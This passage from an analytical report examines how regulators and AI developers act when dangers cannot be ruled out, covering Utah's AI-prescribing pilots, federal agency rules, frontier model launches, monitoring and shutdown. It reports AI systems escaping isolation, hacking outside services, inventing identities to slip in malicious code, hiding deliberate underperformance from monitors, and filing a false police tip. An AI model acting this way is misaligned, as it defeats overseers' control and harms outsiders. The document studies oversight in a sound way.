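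The objection is strong in Heron's case. Suppose the test takes three weeks, and would-be users lose 2 units for each week of delay. Testing first then leads to a total loss of about 10.2 units, slightly more than launching at once with safeguards. A company that counted only the harm from Heron would wait, and its safety file would not include what would-be users lost from the delay.

Some defenders of precaution reply by limiting when it applies. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (Gardiner, 2006) recommends choosing the option with the best worst case only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option already secures, and face other options that could end in disaster. The condition about gains is the hard one to meet for AI. If Heron might speed up medical research, many people care a great deal about what they would lose by holding it.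 Gardiner's rule fits better when the question is whether to release Heron this month or next, because most of the benefit survives a short wait.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds a consistency requirement that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it restrains. If a plausible catastrophe scenario is enough to hold Heron, an equally plausible scenario in which holding it causes a catastrophe must also count. This answers the objection that the precautionary principle forbids everything, but people still have to judge which scenarios are plausible.

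Sunstein himself accepts special caution about catastrophes, and argues that it is worth giving up some benefit to keep options open when a harm can't be undone. That seems right, but permanence alone doesn't favour delay, because the death of a patient waiting for a treatment is also irreversible. Delay is usually the better choice because a short hold does limited harm, while the harm from publishing a dangerous model's weights may not be limited. This argument gets weaker the longer a hold lasts, so a hold should have a date on which somebody must justify it again.

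### Utah loosens its control in stages

A staged release can reduce the harm from delay without accepting the whole risk at once. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company, and three of its pilots use staged release.

| Company | What its AI does | Before a prescription goes out | After it goes out | Later |
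|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for certain chronic conditions | A physician reviews every renewal in phase one | A clinician reviews renewals soon afterwards in phase two | Random samples |
| Legion | Renews some psychiatric prescriptions | A clinician reviews the first 250 requests, and must agree with more than 98% | Clinicians review the next 1,000, and must agree with more than 99% | Samples, and audits after incidents |
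| Nolla Health | Writes new prescriptions for acne | Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions | Physicians review about the next 500 | Less rigorous review |

Legion's figures come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Nolla's figures come from an interview with its chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. In other accounts, Nolla's middle stage ends at the 500th patient.

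If physicians find no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, they can be fairly confident that its serious error rate is below about 3%, but those cases don't show that it is any lower. If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction e of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3%, 100 clean cases in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 500 clean cases, the limit is about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a quick estimate of the limit.

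These limits are too loose to rule out rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 would have a severe reaction that the AI should have foreseen, the first 100 patients have only about a 10% chance of including such a patient, and the first 600 have a 45% chance. Fadul also told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases were realistic and produced no errors, the limit would fall to about 0.03%, but the report gives no error rate for them.

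The restrictions on what the AI may prescribe therefore probably do more for safety than the first hundred reviews. Nolla's AI handles only treatments applied to the skin and passes anything else to clinicians. Doctronic's AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. A mistake within those limits is less likely to be disastrous.

Legion's rules set a pass mark, so it is possible to calculate what they would catch. More than 98% agreement on 250 requests allows at most four disagreements. An AI that clinicians would disagree with 2% of the time in the long run still has about a 44% chance of passing. The same AI would have less than a 1% chance of passing the review of the next 1,000 cases. But clinicians review those cases after the prescriptions have gone out, so around 20 patients would already have received a renewal that a clinician disagreed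 with. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly someone can reach those patients.

Agreement with a clinician is also an imperfect measure of safety. Clinicians make mistakes, and they may go along with the AI's answer if they see it before forming their own opinion.

Checking a sample takes little work, but it is slow to reveal a problem. Suppose an AI in its last stage issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, of which 1% are wrong, and physicians check a random 50. They have about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong in a given week. They need six weeks of checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and by then patients have received about 60 wrong prescriptions. So the last stage also needs other signals, such as complaints and reports from pharmacists.

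The evidence also covers only the kind of patient it came from. Fadul hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13. A clean record with adults would be weak evidence of how the AI handles a 13-year-old, so it would be sensible to start again with review before issue. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) at least requires a new decision, since Nolla may not use its exemption for anything outside its approved proposal and all the parties must sign any amendment.

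### The medical board objects

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical decision, because doses need adjusting, and side effects and drug interactions can appear. Without that decision, a patient may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The board also objected that nobody had consulted it before the state went ahead.

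The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that the pilot was still in phase one, in which a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

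This is a good answer about phase one. If the physicians review carefully, a patient is about as safe as one whose own doctor signs the refill. The answer is weaker for the later phases, which the board had most reason to fear. The letter said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on but gave no figure, so a reader couldn't tell what result would keep the pilot in phase one. Legion's pass marks improve on this. TechRepublic also reports that a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, a medical journal, found meaningful guardrails in the Doctronic pilot but limited evidence from before its launch, and called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results.

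The dispute is also a case of Sunstein's problem, because a suspension would also have done harm. The Utah Department of Commerce says that most of the state's counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, affecting up to 500,000 residents. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine, which can be dangerous. The board compared the AI with a careful doctor, but for some patients the realistic alternative is waiting several weeks to see any doctor. Neither side's letter shows how many such patients there are.

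Two features of Nolla's agreement deal well with missing evidence. Its permission lapses after 12 months unless the parties extend it, so the exemption ends by default if the evidence never arrives. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, which gives the company a financial reason to keep looking for errors after the state stops paying close attention. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that members of the medical board had helped develop this pilot.

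### The US government's rule for its own agencies

Utah set its defaults company by company, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set one for nearly every federal agency in an April 2025 memorandum. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had 365 days to implement a set of minimum practices. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

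An organisation can apply the practices to a product it has bought. The agency tests the AI before deployment, and if it can't see inside the product, it may query the system and study the answers. It writes an assessment of the likely effects, and someone who had no part in the development must review it. Whoever accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign. The agency also monitors the AI, trains its operators, provides a fail-safe where practicable, and gives people a way to appeal.

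An agency can avoid the default in three ways. First, its chief AI officer may waive a practice after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary with the reasons. Second, a pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the officer has certified it. Third, the agency can determine in writing that a use is not high-impact, and it must publish a summary of that determination.

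The deadline was 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The rule had some effect. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. But NASA recorded that nobody had completed the independent review for its one high-impact use, though it said the use had proper guardrails. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

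Agencies rarely used waivers and more often reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two AI assistants. These decisions may well have been right, since a records system doesn't sound like a threat to anyone's rights. But a default that stops non-compliant systems creates an incentive to define the covered systems narrowly, just as a capability threshold creates an incentive to define the capability narrowly.

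The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had retired some tools, including one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. It had also moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", which exempts it from the minimum practices, although the reader had been operating since September 2025. The border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard entries it had filled in. One screening tool, by contrast, gained the high-impact label.

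In late August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal hiring, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that OPM reasoned that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that an AI's summary of a candidate can heavily influence who gets the job even if a person decides.

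The reasoning is sound if the official does the review, but the agency no longer has to test whether that happens. The review is also a lot to ask of a shrinking workforce. In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An exemption from the safeguards granted because a person checks the AI's work should lapse if the agency loses that person. An agency could write that condition into the original determination.

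Homeland Security has since adopted a broader waiver. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. The waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the practices OMB requires. Critics say the officer can waive the department's additional rules without independent review, without telling Congress or the public, and without setting an end date.

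## What have companies done when they could not rule a danger out?

An AI developer writes its own rules, so it doesn't need a waiver when it lacks safety evidence. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five products that they could not show, or found hard to show, were below a danger threshold. The terms of release varied.

### Claude Opus 4 gets the stricter protections

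When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. The company had released all its earlier models under level 2 (ASL-2), which covered refusal training and defences against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 protections had to hold against sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

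In one trial, people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The difference suggested a danger, but writing a better plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon, so the result neither confirmed the danger nor ruled it out.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 while acknowledging that it had not yet determined whether the model needed it. Anthropic called the decision proactive, but its policy required ASL-3 for launch because the company had not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold.

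Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that read prompts and answers in real time and block detailed help with weapons. It also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways past them. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are very large, a limit gives staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to transfer. These limits were still preliminary in May 2025.

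Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect eight days before the launch, made the standard easier to meet by no longer requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders.

Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, also complained that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it built models that needed ASL-3, and had not done so. Anthropic had dropped this promise in March 2025, and the policy then in force required it only to rule out the need for the next level, which Anthropic said it had done. That is a fair answer under the rules as they stood, and a company can rule out a capability without having designed the safeguards for it. But the old promise would have made Anthropic prepare for the next level before it needed to, and Anthropic dropped it two months before the first launch it would have affected.

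### OpenAI's precautionary High ratings

By June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards, more testing and help from outside experts. The next month it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

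Anthropic has a general rule for dangers that nobody can rule out, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not. Under the framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but uses its judgment to decide whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI therefore chose to treat ChatGPT agent as High. That choice probably added little work, because the framework already described the safeguards for High and staff had started building them.

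In September 2026, fourteen months after the first precautionary rating, OpenAI had still neither confirmed the danger nor dismissed it. It treated Astra as High in biology on the same precautionary basis, and noted that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion. If refusals count as correct answers, Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests. It scored 63% on the virology questions (threshold 31%) and 63% on finding errors in unpublished lab protocols (threshold 36%), but only 45% on a similar test that uses published protocols (threshold 54%).

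In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence, this time that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. It held back full access for outside developers at first and opened a programme for vetted security researchers.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of applying only some of the safeguards that its own framework required. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework calls for protections against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous. The framework mentions such autonomy in its description of the risk but not in the requirement.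 Within months of the dispute, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. The breach makes OpenAI's narrow reading look unwise, though it doesn't prove that the disputed safeguards would have prevented it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 people

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the doubt was whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company's threshold at the time. Most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule this out no longer helped, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of their scales. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it.

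Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, though it said that crossing the threshold was getting harder to rule out. The survey is evidence for that conclusion because the 16 respondents knew the job well. But they share an employer, and probably a similar idea of what replacing a researcher would mean, so their matching answers are weaker evidence than independent checks would be.

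A few days after the launch, Anthropic nevertheless published a sabotage risk report, the kind of analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic examined whether Opus 4.6 might misuse its access inside an organisation in ways that made a later catastrophe more likely, and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. METR, an outside organisation, has since reviewed this type of report.

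This is a sensible approach when a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it would only require more analysis, the company can do the analysis without settling the question. But the report could not work as an approval gate for the launch, because customers were already using the model when the report came out.

### What OpenAI stopped for Astra, and when

Doubt about Astra was harder to deal with because OpenAI had written standards for High but not for Critical. The doubt also arose soon after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models behind the breach were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test their full hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI says Astra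 was not involved.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or decided | What stopped or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the breach, dates not published | Its research systems needed stronger isolation | Some reinforcement learning, including part of Astra's, stopped for two weeks. Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet also stopped |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Internal work with Astra stopped wherever it did not meet stricter security controls |
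| 18 August | Astra "may" meet the threshold, and the framework needs revising | The largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, while smaller runs continued |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | The large run restarted, but some small experimental runs stayed on hold |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Release could go ahead |
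| 3 September | OpenAI published the system card | Astra went on general release, with limits on hacking work |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. But the pause is poor evidence of how OpenAI responds to doubt about a threshold. OpenAI linked the pause to the Hugging Face breach in September, and outsiders cannot tell without a start date whether it was over by 7 August. The halt to Astra work that fell short of the new security controls is better evidence, because OpenAI announced it together with the finding.

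The large run had to wait for better security and for more evidence that the models would act as intended, which OpenAI wanted to gather from smaller runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

No regulator ordered the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans. Astra went on sale 27 days after the first announcement, but OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

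### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Some of Astra's most impressive scores were weak evidence that it could break into well-protected systems on its own, as the Critical threshold requires. ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%, uses flaws that were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a broader test of turning known flaws into working attacks.

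The strongest evidence came from longer trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and could then supervise it but not offer ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subagents. It took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

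Astra's results were more mixed in tests by Irregular, an outside security company. It solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert trials it described covered one browser and one operating system. Unless it has stronger unpublished results, OpenAI seems to have read its threshold cautiously. A company that wanted to stay below Critical could have cited Irregular's findings and argued that two systems are not "many".

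### Were the safeguards enough for release?

OpenAI had to show that its safeguards would stop malicious users from causing severe harm with Astra, and that Astra would not cause such harm by acting without permission.

OpenAI relied on several layers of protection against malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) that sought help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers then checked for harmful answers that the model gave anyway. Four outside organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own automated search found new ones that produced help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

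Limits on access probably matter at least as much. Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a small attack that shows a flaw is real) for users with ordinary access, and 92% for vetted users of a programme called Daybreak Blue. In a separate test of advanced hacking work, it fully answers only 3.5% of requests from Daybreak Blue users. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access through Daybreak Blue to follow.

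OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, and that the checks might interrupt tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Individual Daybreak Blue members must also turn on extra account security, because a stolen account would be valuable to an attacker.

The evidence about Astra's own behaviour was less consistent. After the breach, OpenAI designed a test in which a model works on extremely hard hacking problems and can cheat by attacking a nearby system that is off limits. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. But in another test, which included barriers such as "access denied" errors, Astra tried to get round them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

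Astra sometimes attacked off-limits targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Its methods included inventing identities to win outside developers' trust and get malicious code accepted. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute couldn't say how it would behave on a real network. But the 60 cases show that one clean test establishes little, even if it is modelled on a real incident.

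Monitoring is also a weaker second line of defence for Astra than for its predecessor. When testers told models to underperform on a set of questions and hide it, a monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new monitoring for customers also checks actions, but it runs while the model is working and may intervene too late.

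OpenAI said it was confident enough to release Astra because the model follows restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra, but Astra is also better at hacking, so being safer than GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't make it safe enough. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

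### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

If a model has Critical hacking ability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. This was a forecast rather than a promise, but it implied that new rules would be ready in time.

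| What the April 2025 framework called for | What OpenAI did by 3 September 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during the development of a Critical model | It isolated work with Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored its use of tools | Largely, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders found the safeguards sufficient | Yes in procedure, though the full Safeguards Report is not public |
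| A halt to development until Critical standards exist | It stopped some Astra work but continued smaller-scale training while it strengthened its requirements | In part |
| An updated framework first (an expectation) | It announced a revision on 18 August but judged Astra under the old version | No |

OpenAI has a reasonable defence on the halt. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. By the time it announced that Astra was Critical, it had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. It had also set stricter requirements for work on Astra, and could argue that these were the standards the rule required.

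The defence is weaker if outsiders must be able to check the standards. The framework has an appendix with examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI had published nothing as detailed for Critical when it released Astra. Its September announcement gave two goals, stopping malicious users and quickly detecting and containing unauthorised actions, but did not specify how well the safeguards had to perform. OpenAI had also said in the framework that models merely forecast to reach Critical need extra safeguards during development and should be treated with "extreme caution". Pausing work that fell short of the new controls fits that passage, but it is less than a halt to development.

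A rule that takes effect only on a formal finding also gives a company a reason to postpone the finding until its safeguards are ready. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and it published its doubt within a day of forming it, but the rule would not have prevented such a delay. Anthropic's 2025 rule was better in this respect because uncertainty alone was enough to require the stronger protections.

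Outsiders can't tell how much computing work stopped, whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group objected, or what evidence justified restarting the large run. OpenAI also hasn't said when it first concluded internally that Astra was Critical. If that was before 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of a model it already considered Critical. The framework allowed this only if OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard. Publishing the dates of these decisions would answer the question without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

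### What doubt led to

| Launch | Threshold in doubt | Stronger safeguards | Delay | Narrower access | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Weapons | Yes | None announced | No | No |
| ChatGPT agent | Biology, High | Yes | None announced | No | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity, High | Yes | For outside developers only | Yes, for some security work | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | No, but a risk report | None announced | No | No |
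| Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Yes | Yes, length unknown | Yes, for advanced hacking work | No |

When companies could not rule out a danger, they strengthened safeguards in four of the five cases and narrowed access in two. They delayed a whole launch once and never cancelled one.

The difference seems to depend mostly on whether the company already had suitable safeguards. Anthropic had described its ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI its standard for High, before they were needed, so both companies could apply them and launch. OpenAI had no such standard for Critical, so it had to design and test new protections while parts of Astra's development were on hold. Five cases from two companies can't establish this pattern, but they suggest that preparing early for the next threshold would make it easier to be cautious. The promise Anthropic dropped in March 2025 was meant to ensure this kind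 of preparation.

Astra is also the clearest case of a company later resolving its doubt, and OpenAI concluded that the danger was real. One case is little evidence of how often that happens, but it is a reason not to treat "cannot rule out" as a formality.

The absence of publicly known cancellations is weak evidence that companies never cancel, because companies choose which doubts to make public. A company that abandoned a dangerous model before announcing it would have little reason to tell anyone.

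## When should a running system be stopped, and what if no one has shown that people can stop it?

An approval depends on what the testers knew when it was signed, and that knowledge can go out of date quickly. In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained for very long tasks, and the model failed in ways that no pre-deployment test had captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored only limited access. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a job went on, which a short test would not have shown.

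### Which signals should reopen an approval?

| Signal after approval | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed capability | New software lets Heron finish jobs it used to abandon | The decider reviews the approval, and Heron goes back to the old software in the meantime |
| New tools or users | A customer wants to connect Heron to its payment system | The new use waits, and existing uses continue |
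| Failed safeguard | Somebody publishes a prompt that gets past Heron's refusals | The company repairs the safeguard or withdraws the function it protected |
| Unauthorised action | Heron opens a server it was told to leave alone | The session pauses and a person investigates |
| Loss of monitoring | The monitor crashes, or staff move Heron to machines it doesn't cover | Heron stops until the monitor is working again |

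OpenAI's legal compliance framework covers the first two. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must update its reports if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. New tools are the easiest signal to act on, because somebody has to grant the access. A change in capability is much harder to notice, because users can find a better way to use Heron without anyone at the company changing anything.

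Loss of monitoring deserves the strictest response because it hides the other signals. It is also the signal staff are most likely to treat as a routine fault and fix while work continues, because nothing bad has visibly happened. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was running unmonitored, and Fortune reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which it did not name.

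### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule for unauthorised actions, announced in August 2026, is that paged staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before anyone is paged, detectors that use little compute send suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more. The investigators examine the whole sequence of activity, including the model's tool use and any reasoning they can read, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

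OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, so a company with 1,000 chips running models would need about 200 more to monitor them, though the overhead varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI had earlier monitored mainly its internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it thought were the riskiest. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

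Under the 30-minute rule, the activity keeps running while staff investigate. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can instead pause a session first and alert the user, who may let it continue after judging that the alarm was false. Pausing first is safer, although here the person clearing the alarm is also the one who wants the job finished. Whether pausing first is practical for a company depends on how many of its alarms are false.

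### Why nearly all the first alerts are false

Suppose people run a million sessions with Heron, ten of which are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990). Fewer than 1% of its alerts are real, even though its error rates sound excellent.

A second check, which takes more resources to run, then keeps 95% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 9 true alerts (9.5 × 0.95) and 20 false ones (1,000 × 0.02), so nearly a third of the alerts that reach a person are real. But between them, the two checks miss about one of the ten harmful sessions.

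The result depends heavily on how rare harm is, which nobody knows beforehand.

| Harmful sessions per million | Share of alerts that are real after the first check | Share that are real after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 31% |
| 100 | 9% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 98% |

In practice, more than 2% of the false alerts may remain after the second check, because whatever made a harmless session trigger the first monitor may well trigger the second.

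The number of alerts also determines how many people have to be on duty. If the million sessions happen in one day and each alert takes half an hour to investigate, the first monitor's alerts alone would keep 21 people busy around the clock. The 29 alerts that remain after the second check would take up about 60% of one person's time. But alerts arrive at irregular intervals, so with one person on duty, about 60% of them would come in while that person was still working on an earlier one, and would miss a 30-minute deadline. With three people on duty, about 1 in 40 would arrive while all three were busy.

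With so few false alerts, pausing first looks reasonable. The company would interrupt about 20 harmless sessions in a million for half an hour each, and it would halt 9 harmful sessions up to half an hour sooner. The case for pausing first is less clear for a large training run, because a pause leaves far more computing power idle.

### The alert worked, but the stop did not

An incident on 20 September 2026 tested OpenAI's rule. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run found a gap in the network filtering around it and sent questions through the gap to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after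 the alert.

Twelve minutes is quick, but if the 30-minute rule applied, the run went on for about two hours too long. An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen an alert, so the countdown should continue after it. OpenAI responded by pausing all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would never resume training the model involved.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, but that shutdown still required human involvement at the time.

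On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping the models in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research workload that runs a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops too. This is the right way for a stop mechanism to fail, and it also prevents a model from running unnoticed after the system that tracks it has crashed.

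Nine days later OpenAI described a second change. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway.

The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the model. On the September timeline, a person who decided as soon as they acknowledged the alert would have ended the run about 16 minutes after the agent's first question. A team that used its full half-hour would have taken about 43 minutes. So Control Room removes most of the delay OpenAI had in September, and most of what remains is the time people take to notice and decide.

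Halting a model's output doesn't recall an email it has sent or end a program it has started on someone else's server. The figure also applies to research work inside OpenAI. Stan cites experts who doubt that a switch is enough for a large public model, because the model runs across data centres built to have no single point of failure, and the developer may not control all of them.

Restarting a stopped system needs its own approval gate. After the July breach, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way for its models to run code. It then reviewed each paused workload to decide whether it could safely resume, and prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to better-protected systems. Reviewing workloads individually is slower than restarting them all together, but a bad decision restarts only one of them.

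### Months before anyone told the people affected

Stopping an agent doesn't help an outsider whose system it has already entered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

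Anthropic had a similar case in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

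Neither incident seems to have done much harm, but that was partly luck. A false murder tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and only the police could have prevented that, if they knew where the tip came from. Only the owner of a breached portal can fix the flaw and check what has leaked. A company's escalation rules therefore need a deadline for telling outsiders, separate from the deadline for stopping the system. It could be a day or two after the company confirms that its model touched someone else's system, even if the investigation has barely begun.

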